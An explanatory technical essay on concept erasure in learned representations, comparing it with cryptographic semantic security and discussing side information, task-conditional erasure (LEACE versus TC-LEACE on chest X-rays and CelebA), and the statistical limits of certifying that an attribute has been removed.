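The textbook chapter *Cryptography* quotes a motto from 1982: "A good disguise should not reveal the person's height." Hiding the message as a whole is not enough if an observer can still learn one of its attributes.

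An amount is negligible if, as the key length n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fixed power of 1/n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n² is not. The requirement is strict because small advantages add up. An attacker with an advantage of 1/n² who can make repeated independent guesses needs only about n⁴ of them to be nearly certain, which is a polynomial number. A negligible advantage remains negligible after any polynomial number of attempts.

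Semantic security also has an equivalent form that resembles the independence condition. It requires that no polynomial-time observer can tell the encryptions of any two chosen messages apart with more than a negligible advantage. This is weaker than zero mutual information, which requires the groups to have the same distribution.

#### An encrypted attribute

Basic RSA would not protect a binary attribute. If the message is either "tube" or "no tube", anyone can encrypt both with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme avoids this by adding randomness, so that each message has many possible encryptions.

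The scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The recipient picks two prime numbers, say 7 and 11, and keeps them secret. The recipient publishes their product, 77, and a number that is not a square modulo either prime, such as 6. To encrypt 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with 77 and takes the remainder after division by 77. To encrypt 1, the sender multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. With the random number 2, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 24. With 3, a 0 becomes 9 and a 1 becomes 54.

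The recipient divides by 7 and looks at the remainder. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. The values 4 and 9 leave remainders of 4 and 2, which are squares, so the bit is 0. The values 24 and 54 leave 3 and 5, which are not squares, so the bit is 1. Someone who does not know the primes has to decide whether a number is a square modulo their product. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that this is infeasible when the primes have hundreds of digits.

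If A is a bit and Z is its encryption, I(Z;A) is 1 bit, because Z determines A. The V-information is negligible for polynomial-time observers without the key, but it is 1 bit for the key holder.

#### Why the bounded definition holds up

The class of polynomial-time observers covers the attackers that cryptographers expect to meet. It includes any ordinary computer program that remains practical as its inputs grow, and therefore every classifier in this field, so nobody has to guess which architecture the attacker will choose.

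The class of polynomial-time observers is also closed under composition. Suppose a processing step takes n² operations, so its output has at most n² symbols, and an observer then takes up to (n²)³ = n⁶ operations to examine it. The total is about n⁶, which is still polynomial. An attacker who processes the encrypted text before attacking it therefore remains in the class that the guarantee covers.

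This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' example, in which decryption raises the V-information. Their processing step uses the private key, and no known polynomial-time algorithm can decrypt without it. Any helpful function t raises the V-information, even if no one can compute it, whereas semantic security concerns only functions that an attacker could compute.

Finally, the guarantee includes the assumption it depends on. Blum and Goldwasser describe a public-key scheme in which no polynomial-time eavesdropper can compute any partial information about the messages unless there is an efficient way to factor large numbers. This covers only passive attackers, who listen but do not interfere. Breaking the scheme within these limits would also provide a fast factoring method, which mathematicians have long sought without success.

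### Which of these properties concept erasure has

Linear guardedness does not cover all feasible attackers, because anyone who can train a linear probe on a set of vectors can also train a small neural network on them. Nonlinear erasers aim to protect against a broader class of attackers. Akbari and colleagues want the attribute to stay undetectable even after an adversary applies any further feature map. Their method measures dependence using functions of limited norm, because unlimited ones would find patterns in any finite sample even if Z and A were independent. With a characteristic kernel, a measured dependence of exactly zero would make every later step safe. When it is only near zero, the norm limit matters, because rescaling a function can take it outside the limit.

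Linear erasure protects against linear observers, but this protection is guaranteed to survive further processing only if all of that processing is linear. A single softmax, or one layer of a typical neural network, can make the attribute linearly recoverable again. A representation that is exactly independent of the attribute stays independent however it is processed, but training on finite data rarely achieves exact independence.

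None of these erasers rests on a hardness assumption. The theorem in *LEACE* does not need one, so its protection against linear models under convex losses would survive any advance in computing, which is an advantage over encryption. But the theorem gives no reason to think that recovery by other models is difficult, and on the four points a single multiplication is enough to recover the attribute. For nonlinear erasers, Simai and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a method has removed the attribute or only made it harder to recover. A cryptographer could accept an attribute that is only harder to recover if there were a proof that recovering it would also solve a problem believed to be infeasible. The evidence for nonlinear erasers is that a particular list of probes failed, and in Akbari and colleagues' side experiment, a support vector machine succeeded where neural networks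 had performed at chance.

Erasure also has no parameter like the key length in cryptography, which can be increased to make an attacker's advantage as small as desired. A fixed threshold such as 0.01 bits of mutual information can allow an observer to guess a balanced binary attribute correctly 55.9% of the time. If a hospital released 25 scans of the same patient and the errors were independent, a majority vote over the guesses would be right about 72% of the time.

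A hospital could combine the two approaches by encrypting the part of a representation that reveals the attribute. For the four points, it would release the first coordinate and an encrypted bit that records whether the signs agree. Recipients without the key could use only the first coordinate, as if the hospital had deleted the second. The hospital could decrypt the bit and restore the original pair, which deletion would not allow.

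The attribute would still be in the released data. If the key leaked, or someone built a quantum computer large enough to factor the hospital's public number, people could recover the attribute from every copy already released. The hospital could truthfully claim that the attribute is hidden from anyone who lacks the key and cannot break the cipher, but not that the released data has zero mutual information with the attribute.

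## What the observer already knows

Most people cannot read the hospital's encrypted bit, but anyone with the key can. The key is side information, meaning anything an observer knows besides the representation. Side information also matters under the stricter standard of removal, because a representation can have zero mutual information with A and still reveal A completely to someone who knows one more bit.

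### The one-time pad

Let A and K each be 0 or 1, with K decided by a fair coin toss. The hospital releases Z = A + K, except that Z is 0 when both are 1. This is the one-time pad for a single bit.

| A | K | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Z is 0 half the time whatever A is, so I(Z;A) = 0 and an observer who sees only Z cannot guess A better than one who sees nothing. An observer who also has K can read A from the table. This does not violate the data processing inequality, which covers only computation on Z alone.

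The key must stay secret, and the hospital must not use it twice. Suppose the hospital hides two unrelated attributes of one patient, A₁ and A₂, with the same key K. Each released bit is independent of both attributes, but the two bits are equal exactly when A₁ and A₂ are equal. An observer who has both bits therefore learns whether the attributes are equal.

The four points also form a one-time pad. The second coordinate is a random sign, and the first is the same sign if A is "same" and the opposite sign if A is "different". Each coordinate alone carries 0 bits about A, so deleting either one erases A perfectly. Suppose two hospitals hold the same patients' records and each publishes them with a different coordinate deleted. Each file has zero mutual information with A, but anyone who downloads both has the original pairs and therefore the full bit about A.

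*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) examines this problem for anonymised datasets that several organisations release independently about overlapping populations. An anonymisation scheme composes securely if its guarantee still holds under such releases. As more organisations publish data, each finds it harder to know what the others have released about the same person.

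### Conditional mutual information

Let S be the side information. The conditional mutual information is the drop in the best achievable log loss when an observer who already has S also sees Z:

I(Z;A|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|Z,S).

For the one-time pad with S = K, the conditional mutual information I(Z;A | S) is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, although I(Z;A) is 0. It can also be smaller than I(Z;A). If Z is a copy of S, it may provide a lot of information about A to an observer without S, but it adds nothing for one who has S.

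The two quantities are related by

I(Z;A|S) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;S|A) − I(Z;S).

A perfect eraser makes the first term on the right zero. If Z and S are also unrelated within each group of A, the second term is zero, and the conditional mutual information is then zero because it cannot be negative. For example, suppose that A is gender, S is a person's first name, and names are unrelated to Z among people of the same gender. An observer who knows the name may be able to guess the gender, but Z does not improve the guess.

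No useful representation is safe against every possible S. Suppose Z is independent of a binary A but not constant. Then some yes/no question about Z has both answers among the records. If S records whether that answer matches A, anyone who has both S and Z can work out A. This S is artificial, but a second release can have the same effect, as the example of the two hospitals showed.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the counterpart for a restricted class of observers:

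I_V(Z→A|S) = H_V(A|S) − H_V(A|S,Z).

Two probes can estimate how much Z reveals about an attribute beyond what S reveals. One receives S and a row of zeros in place of Z, and the other receives S and Z. This method was used to measure how much a language model's layers reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. For the model ELMo, subtracting the score of a word-only probe from that of a layer-only probe suggested that this information fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the two upper layers. When both probes received the word, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits.

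The choice of V also determines whether the observer can combine S with Z. A logistic model that receives both coordinates of the four points gains nothing, because it gives the first coordinate the same weight whatever the second one is. If the observer instead fits a separate logistic model for each value of the second coordinate, the first coordinate reveals A completely. "A linear observer who knows S" can therefore mean either one model with S as an extra input or a separate model for each value of S, and the second kind is stronger.

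### What the task label gives away

Side information is often the task label W. He and colleagues examine an X-ray release in which W is whether the patient has a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and A is whether the image shows a chest tube. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so an observer can learn a lot about A from the diagnosis alone. In their data, 39% of the images with a pneumothorax show a tube, compared with 1% of the others.

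He and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning A. Imputation is guessing A from W without using the representation. Conditional leakage is the information Z gives about A among patients with the same W, measured by the conditional mutual information I(Z;A|W).

Imputation is a term from survey research for filling in missing answers. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, applied it to attacks on trained models. Their attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to infer a missing attribute, such as ethnicity. In one test, the attacker picked the 100 records most likely to belong to Hispanic people. An attacker with 5,000 other records from the same population was right about 62% of them without access to the model, and 64% with full access to its internals. With only 50 other records, the figures were 24% and 50%. Access to the model therefore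 helped little when the attacker already knew the population well, and a lot when the attacker did not.

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fundamental leakage" for what a task's label reveals about an attribute. A service that learns the label must learn at least this much about the attribute. In a dataset of faces, for example, the label "attractive" is correlated with gender, so a person who agrees to have their attractiveness rated also reveals something about their gender.

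Stadler and colleagues also prove that a representation cannot be both useful and hide everything beyond the label when any input could have any label. If the representation helps an observer guess the label, it also helps to guess some other attribute about as much, even for an observer who already knows the label. When they trained models to hide the attribute that leaked most, they could always find another that leaked. Hiding one named attribute, as He and colleagues aim to do, is an easier goal.

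#### The imputation ceiling

He and colleagues measure imputation with AUROC, counting ties as half. They define β as the difference in how common the task label is between the two groups:

β = P(W=1|A=1) − P(W=1|A=0).

For the X-rays this is 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. Take a random patient with a tube and a random patient without one, and rank them by diagnosis alone. The ranking is right if only the first has a pneumothorax, wrong if only the second has one, and tied otherwise. The probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong equals β, so the AUROC is ½ + β/2. If β is negative, the observer reverses the ranking. The best AUROC from W alone is therefore

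½ + |β|/2,

which is 0.886 for the X-rays.

If Z reveals nothing about A beyond W, no attack on Z can exceed this ceiling, because Z is then only a noisy version of W for predicting A. An attack that exceeds the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but one that stays below it does not rule leakage out, since the attacker may have extracted the diagnosis badly and the treatment well.

### Why global and within-task removal conflict

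A representation can be linearly guarded across all patients (global) or separately among patients who share a task label (within-task). He and colleagues prove that if W and A are associated, a representation with both properties cannot keep a linear signal about W.

Within-task guardedness means that any linear score computed from Z has average g₁ for patients with a pneumothorax and g₀ for patients without, whether or not they have a tube. The average is then g₀ + 0.88(g₁ − g₀) for all patients with a tube and g₀ + 0.11(g₁ − g₀) for all patients without one, a difference of β(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so every linear score has the same average for patients with and without a pneumothorax.

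A global eraser that keeps the diagnosis must distort the scores within each diagnosis. Suppose a score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for those without, whether or not they have a tube. The eraser can equalise the average scores of patients with and without tubes by subtracting β, the difference between the two averages, from the score of every patient with a tube.

| Patient | Average score before | Average score after |
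|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax, no tube | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax and tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Tube, no pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |

Patients with and without a tube now both average 0.11. But the score is worse at detecting treated pneumothoraces, which look almost like healthy chests. It also now leaks information about the tube, because among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score 0.77 lower. Before the edit, the score carried no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

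The conflict extends beyond linear erasure, because the same proof works with any bounded function of Z in place of the linear score. If I(Z;A) = 0, W and A are associated, and Z carries any information about W, then I(Z;A|W) > 0. When W and A are not associated, both quantities can be zero, but I(Z;A) = 0 does not guarantee I(Z;A|W) = 0. For example, if W and A are independent fair bits, the hospital could encrypt A with W as the key of a one-time pad and release the result as Z. Z would be independent of A but would reveal it to everyone who knows the diagnosis.

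Protecting the task signal does not resolve the conflict either. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds to LEACE the condition that the covariance between the representation and the task label must stay the same. As He and colleagues point out, such an eraser keeps the linear task signal by design, so whenever W and A are associated, it must leave a linear signal about A within at least one task label. In their X-ray tests, linear models trained on its output came within 0.009 AUROC of those trained on LEACE's.

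### TC-LEACE

He and colleagues propose an eraser that drops the global requirement. Task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, makes the average representation of the two attribute groups equal within each task label. Its formula has the same form as that of LEACE:

Z = X − M⁺P_C M(X − μ).

As before, X is the original representation, μ its mean and M the whitening matrix. The only change is that P_C picks out up to two directions instead of one. These are the differences in means between patients with and without a tube, calculated separately for those with a pneumothorax and those without. Among affine erasers that equalise the tube and no-tube means within each task label, TC-LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the representation.

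The hospital needs to know each patient's diagnosis and tube status for the records on which it fits the eraser. It can then apply the same formula to every record, without knowing either label for new patients.

TC-LEACE deliberately leaves an overall association between Z and A, which equals

Cov(Z,A) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × Cov(Z,W),

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of patients with a tube among those with and without a pneumothorax (39% and 1%). A linear observer can still predict the tube, but on the records used for fitting, only as far as the diagnosis predicts it. Nonlinear observers may learn more, as they can after LEACE.

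### The chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested the erasers on 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. RAD-DINO, a vision model trained on chest radiographs, turned each image into 768 numbers. The attackers trained on some patients' erased representations, labeled with tube status, then predicted tube status for other patients. Each attack used logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. One attacker received only Z, and another also received the diagnosis. For the second, the researchers compared only patients with the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis could not help. All figures are AUROCs.

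| Test | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker predicts tube from Z, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker predicts tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear model detects pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network detects pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The output of LEACE would pass two common audits, even though it still reveals the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the records used to fit the eraser, scored exactly 0.5, as it must. The attack on all patients scored 0.804, below the imputation ceiling of 0.886, so the release seems to reveal no more than the diagnosis does. But the attacker who compared patients with the same diagnosis scored 0.771, above the noise threshold of 0.578 that He and colleagues had set by shuffling the tube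 labels and repeating the attack.

The first test misses this leak because its AUROC is computed over all pairs of a patient with a tube and a patient without one, and only about 20% of those pairs share a diagnosis. LEACE had disrupted the attacker's ranking on the other 80%.

LEACE also lowered the linear pneumothorax model's AUROC by 0.176, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between patients with different tube status. This matches the table of scores above. The chance that the linear model ranked a treated pneumothorax above a chest with neither condition fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. With TC-LEACE, that chance was about 0.89 and the total loss in AUROC was 0.042.

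TC-LEACE therefore recovered most of the lost usefulness at about the same leakage within each diagnosis. An attacker with a neural network could still detect tubes, and an auditor who ignored the diagnosis would wrongly rate TC-LEACE as the leakier of the two erasers (0.857 against 0.804).

One of its two directions was also poorly estimated. Only 170 of the images show a tube without a pneumothorax, and the eraser was fitted on about 100 of them, in 768 dimensions. On new patients, logistic regression did slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606). When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the records to be released, logistic regression fell to chance within both diagnoses after TC-LEACE (0.502 and 0.483) but not after LEACE (0.564 and 0.530). Too little data therefore does not fully explain the leak that remains after LEACE.

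A third method, orthogonalisation, which other researchers had proposed for medical images, made things worse. It subtracts from each patient's representation the part that a regression on the attribute predicts. For patients with a tube, that part includes much of the ordinary signal of a pneumothorax, so their representations end up different from those of untreated patients with the same diagnosis. Across three vision models, orthogonalisation raised the neural network's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure.

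This evidence comes from one attribute pair in one dataset, which the researchers had explored before they fixed their analysis plan. Two other vision models showed the same pattern.

### The face photographs

To see how the effects depend on β, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes/no labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They formed 85 pairs of labels, with one label as W and the other as A, and computed representations with four general-purpose vision models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE). The strength of association, |β|, ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was highest for smiling and high cheekbones.

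After LEACE, an attacker who knew W still reached an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 among people with the same W, depending on the vision model. That is 91.5% to 97.3% of the attacker's advantage over chance without erasure. Most of the remaining advantage came from nonlinear attacks. A linear attacker who saw only Z reached 0.538 to 0.554, while a neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903.

TC-LEACE helped only where the association was strong. In the third of the pairs with the largest |β|, it removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused on pairs of people who differ in A. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the lowest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes up to two directions and LEACE removes one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so that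 part of the preregistered hypothesis failed. Leakage within task labels was slightly lower than after LEACE, by 0.004 to 0.009.

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the conflict between the two kinds of guardedness determines how far global erasure must shift the groups' scores. A hospital can calculate the resulting loss from the original representations before it erases anything. On CelebA, this calculation accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the measured loss. On the X-rays, the calculated loss was 0.146, somewhat higher than the measured 0.128, because LEACE equalises the means only approximately for new patients.

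The same gap appears with text. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports tests that used a separate linear probe for the attribute within each task class. On Bias in Bios, most erasers left high leakage within professions even though they met the limit on global linear leakage. An observer who knows that a biography describes a surgeon can then still guess the surgeon's gender much better than chance.

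### Stating the side information

Both definitions of removal need to be conditioned on S, the information the observer already has. The strict claim becomes I(Z;A|S) = 0, and the weaker one becomes I_V(Z→A|S) < ε, each for a stated S. Leaving S out assumes that the observer has only the representation. This is a strong assumption for a hospital that sends out diagnoses with its files. Even without them, an observer can estimate the diagnosis from Z, because the hospital released Z for that purpose.

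Whether to remove A globally or within task labels depends on what the recipient may learn. Recipients of the X-rays may learn the diagnosis, and with it the 39% chance of a tube. Global removal would damage the diagnosis while hiding only what they are allowed to infer, so removal within each diagnosis fits better. An employer who wants a screening score to have the same average for men and women, whatever their professions, needs global removal. An employer who accepts differences that follow from profession needs removal within each profession. Fairness researchers call these requirements demographic parity and equalised odds, respectively, and He and colleagues describe the two kinds of guardedness as their linear versions.

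Removal within task labels accounts for only one piece of side information, the diagnosis. A participating hospital might also have a patient's age, an earlier scan or a date of admission, and any of these could expose the tube even if someone who knows only the diagnosis can learn nothing about it from Z. If recipients must not learn anything about the tube, even through the diagnosis, the hospital has to remove the diagnosis too.

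## What a finite sample can show

Zero mutual information and guardedness are claims about a whole population, including records nobody has collected yet, but a hospital checking a release has only a finite sample. Proving from a sample that a representation leaks an attribute is much easier than proving that it does not.

### What a probe can prove

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on some records, then uses it to predict a balanced attribute for 10,000 others and gets 55% right. Guessing would get 50% on average, with a standard error of half a percentage point, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The probe beats chance, which is enough to show that I(Z;A) is above zero. If its true accuracy is 55%, then I(Z;A) is at least 0.007 bits by Fano's inequality. How the researcher found the probe doesn't matter, as long as the 10,000 records played no part in training or choosing it.

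A probe that scores 50% shows only that this model, trained in this way on this many records, failed to detect the attribute. Suppose Z has 768 coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1 within each group, and the two groups' means are 0.5 apart. The best linear rule is then right 59.9% of the time. A simple probe that uses the difference between the groups' average training vectors as its direction would be right about 52.7% of the time with 1,000 training records and 59.3% with 100,000. A researcher with 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for testing could easily mistake 52.7% for chance, and an observer with more data would predict the attribute more accurately.

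A good probe can miss information that is still in a representation. Simai and colleagues edited the internal states of a language model with MiMiC, a formula that matches the means and covariances of two groups, here toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes recovered toxicity from the edited states with 71.3% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They then applied the inverse of the formula and trained new probes, which reached 84.9%. A reversible computation leaves mutual information unchanged, so the edited states already contained the information that the second set of probes used.

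Erasers also depend on the sample used to fit them. LEACE makes the group means exactly equal only on its fitting records, so a difference remains on new records. He and colleagues show that the squared length of this difference, in whitened coordinates, scales with d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n the number of fitting records. For two equally large groups it is about 4d/n. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 fitting records, that is 0.31, and if the groups are roughly normal, the best linear rule identifies the group correctly about 61% of the time. With 100,000 fitting records, it does so about 53.5% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.55, roughly in line with the 0.538 to 0.554 that linear attackers reached on the face photographs after LEACE.

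### Estimating V-information

For a restricted class of observers, a sample can give an upper bound on the leak as well as a lower one. Xu and colleagues estimate V-information by finding the predictors in V with the lowest loss on N sampled records, with and without Z. Call the result Î. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V(Z→A) − Î| ≤ 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

The natural logarithm of every probability that a predictor in V assigns must lie between −B and B, so B limits how extreme the forecasts can be. R is the Rademacher complexity of V, which measures how well its predictors can fit random noise on N records.

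With B = 5 nats, no predictor may give any answer a probability below 0.7%. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the second term is

10 × √(2 × 3.00/10,000) ≈ 0.24 nats.

The V-information of a balanced binary attribute is at most 0.69 nats if V can return the base rate. An estimate of exactly zero would still allow a leak of about a third of that maximum, before adding the complexity term, and the bound holds with only 90% probability. The second term shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so bringing it down to 0.01 nats takes about 6 million records. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly smaller threshold of 0.01 bits, which takes about 12.5 million. With the 397,340 biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset, the term would be 0.04 nats.

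The complexity term can be small for simple families. Xu and colleagues calculate it for predictors that return a bell curve centred on a linear function of Z. If the representation and the attribute both have length at most 1, and the weights are similarly limited, the bound with 10,000 records is 0.32 nats, of which the complexity term contributes only 0.03. But V-information in this family cannot exceed 0.5 nats, so the bound is too wide to certify much.

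For large neural networks, the complexity term can make the bound useless. A network that can memorise its training records will predict their attributes almost perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin toss. Î is then close to 0.69 nats although the true value is zero, and the bound has to be wide enough to cover the difference. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has found the best predictors in V for the sample. Standard training finds them for logistic models but may not for neural networks, and a poorly trained network makes Î too low.

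#### Testing on held-out records

Such bounds are loose because they cover every predictor in V at once and every possible distribution of the data. A researcher can avoid the complexity term by fitting a probe on some records and measuring its loss on others. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the standard interval for a loss that lies between 0 and F: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over N held-out records is within

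F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of the probe's true loss. With F = 5, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.07 nats, whatever the size of the network. If the researcher restricts the probe's forecasts to between 40% and 60%, the losses vary by only 0.41 nats, and the interval narrows to less than 0.006 nats.

Held-out loss measures one probe, and the best predictor in V may have a lower loss. For a balanced attribute, a held-out loss of 0.50 nats shows that the V-information is at least 0.69 − 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.12 nats. A held-out loss of 0.69 nats shows that the probe does no better than always predicting 50%, but it puts no upper limit on the V-information. An upper limit requires a bound that covers every predictor in V, such as the one from Xu and colleagues.

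### Estimating mutual information

Most recent methods for estimating mutual information train a neural network to distinguish real pairs, each a representation with its own attribute, from shuffled pairs, in which the attribute comes from another record.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) gives each pair a positive score f(z,a). For a batch of n records, its estimate is the average over i of

ln [ f(zᵢ,aᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ f(zᵢ,aⱼ)) ].

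The sum in the denominator includes f(zᵢ,aᵢ), so the fraction can't exceed n and the estimate can't exceed ln n. McAllester and Stratos tested CPC on pairs of vectors whose mutual information was known to be 106 nats. With n = 128 samples per batch, the estimate was 4.85 nats, which is ln 128.

The NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no such ceiling but can be extremely unstable. It relies on the ratio r of a pair's probability among real pairs to its probability among shuffled pairs. Over all shuffled pairs, r averages exactly 1, but a few very rare pairs with enormous ratios can account for most of that average. A sample usually misses them and occasionally contains one. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with the correct r, the variance of the estimate is at least

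(e^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true mutual information in nats. If I is 10, n has to be about 22,000 before this lower limit on the variance falls to 1.

Neither problem matters much for a binary attribute such as gender. Its entropy is at most 0.69 nats, which CPC can represent with a batch of two, and the limit on the NWJ variance is then at most 1/n. The problems do matter when measuring how much of the original representation survives erasure, I(Z;X), which can be hundreds of bits.

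McAllester and Stratos prove that this difficulty applies to any procedure that returns a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With N ≥ 50 samples, such a procedure returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. For 10,000 records the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits. Guaranteeing that an eraser has kept 100 bits about the original would take more than 90 trillion records. Their proof uses the fact that N draws from a set of many times N² equally likely values rarely contain a repeat. A sample without repeats looks the same whether the set is that large or infinite, so a safe lower bound has to allow for the smaller set.

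#### Estimates near zero

After erasure, the mutual information between the representation and the attribute should be close to zero. Estimators mislead in this range for another reason, which is that CPC and NWJ estimate lower bounds that are tight only if the network has learned the right scores. A low estimate, like a probe's low accuracy, may mean that little information is left or that the network failed to find it.

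Song and Ermon tested whether estimators respect basic properties of mutual information, such as being zero for independent variables. On images, no estimator passed every test. Methods that model the probability distributions explicitly did badly when the mutual information was low, and they failed the independence test. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. Their method was by far the most accurate on the vectors with 106 nats. On pairs of news articles shuffled to be unrelated, it returned −2.38 bits, although mutual information is never negative. That error is small next to the 120 bits they estimated for related articles, but it is more than twice the maximum entropy of a binary attribute.

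For a balanced binary attribute, H(A) is 1 bit, so we only need to estimate the loss when predicting A from Z. The natural estimate is a probe's held-out loss, but a better probe might still exist.

### Why certifying zero requires assumptions

To certify that I(Z;A) is below 0.01 bits, a researcher needs an upper bound on it. No procedure can give a useful upper bound from a finite sample for every distribution, as the following construction shows.

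Suppose a continuous representation Z is independent of a balanced binary attribute A. We can build a second population by drawing a trillion vectors from the distribution of Z and permanently assigning each one an attribute by coin toss. Each record in this population is one of these vectors, chosen at random, with its assigned attribute. Z then determines A, so I(Z;A) is 1 bit.

A sample of 10,000 records from the second population has only about a 0.00005 probability of containing a repeated vector. Without a repeat, the sample can't be distinguished from one drawn from the first population, because each vector's attribute value looks like a fresh coin toss. Any procedure that usually certifies the first population must therefore also certify the second for some choices of list and coin tosses. If a procedure may certify a dependent representation at most 5% of the time, it can certify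 a truly independent one only about 5% of the time.

Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, prove a related result for continuous variables. In their construction, one variable reveals the other very precisely in a share ε of cases, where ε is so small that the sample probably contains none of them. The mutual information is at least aε, where a grows with the precision and has no upper limit. For a binary attribute, the rare cases can add at most ε bits, so this construction does not rule out certification, but the list of a trillion vectors does.

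Ruling out such populations requires assumptions. Pichler and colleagues show that entropy can be estimated with a guaranteed margin of error if the representation lies in a known, bounded region and a known limit applies to how steeply its density can change. Mutual information can then be calculated from entropies. Both assumptions are necessary, and the sample cannot test them. Their estimator counts how many records fall into each cell of a grid, and one part of its error bound is

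ln(1 + (M^K − 1)/N),

where K is the number of coordinates and M the number of intervals per coordinate. For a BERT vector, K is 768. Even with two intervals per coordinate and 10,000 records, this part alone is 523 nats.

The problem is much easier if Z takes few values. Suppose the hospital releases one of 16 equally common codes per patient instead of a vector. With 10,000 records, each code has about 625 patients, so the hospital can estimate how common the attribute is within each code to about two percentage points. If the codes are independent of the attribute, the hospital can then put an upper limit well below 0.01 bits on the leak.

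A known density also helps. If the hospital scales every vector to a length of at most 1 and adds independent normal noise with variance 50 to each coordinate, the noisy vector has at most 0.01 nats of mutual information with the original and, by the data processing inequality, with the attribute. This holds for any distribution of the vectors, because the hospital knows the distribution of the noise it added. Unfortunately, the same bound limits what the noisy vector reveals about the diagnosis to 0.01 nats.

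### Independence tests

A researcher can also test for dependence without training a probe. The permutation test with HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence that Obliviator minimises, works as follows:

1. Calculate HSIC between the representations and the attributes in the sample.
2. Shuffle the attributes among the records, which breaks any link between the two, and calculate HSIC again. Repeat this several hundred times.
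3. Reject independence if the original value is among the highest 5%.

If Z and A are independent, the original pairing is no different from a random shuffle, so the test rejects independence at most about 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution and any kernel, which makes a rejection strong evidence of a leak. A failure to reject is not similarly strong evidence that there is no leak, because the test would fail to reject for the trillion-vector population almost as often as for an independent one.

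The chance of detecting a real dependence, called the test's power, also depends on the kernel. On the four points, more data does not help a test with a linear kernel, because the group means are equal. With a Gaussian kernel (γ = ¼), 100 records are enough to reject independence. A very wide Gaussian kernel, however, behaves almost like a linear one. If the kernel is very narrow and every vector is different, each record is similar only to itself, so HSIC is the same for every shuffle and the test can't detect anything.

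### How Simai and colleagues checked their eraser

Simai and colleagues' theorem requires exact independence, which training may not achieve, so their evidence for the trained erasers comes from probes and a permutation test.

Simai and colleagues' main probe is a neural network with five hidden layers of 128 units, which they note is stronger than the single-hidden-layer network used in much earlier work. They trained it three times on each erased representation and reported the highest accuracy, which makes the test stricter. But they also trained each eraser with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off between profession or tweet accuracy and leakage. This favours runs in which the probes happened to do badly, so a typical run may leak more.

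They then tried other kinds of probe. The table gives the accuracy at predicting the attribute from erased BERT representations.

| Dataset | Attribute | Always guessing the most common value | Network with four layers | SVM with Gaussian kernel | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets, mention task | Race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
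| Tweets, sentiment task | Race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

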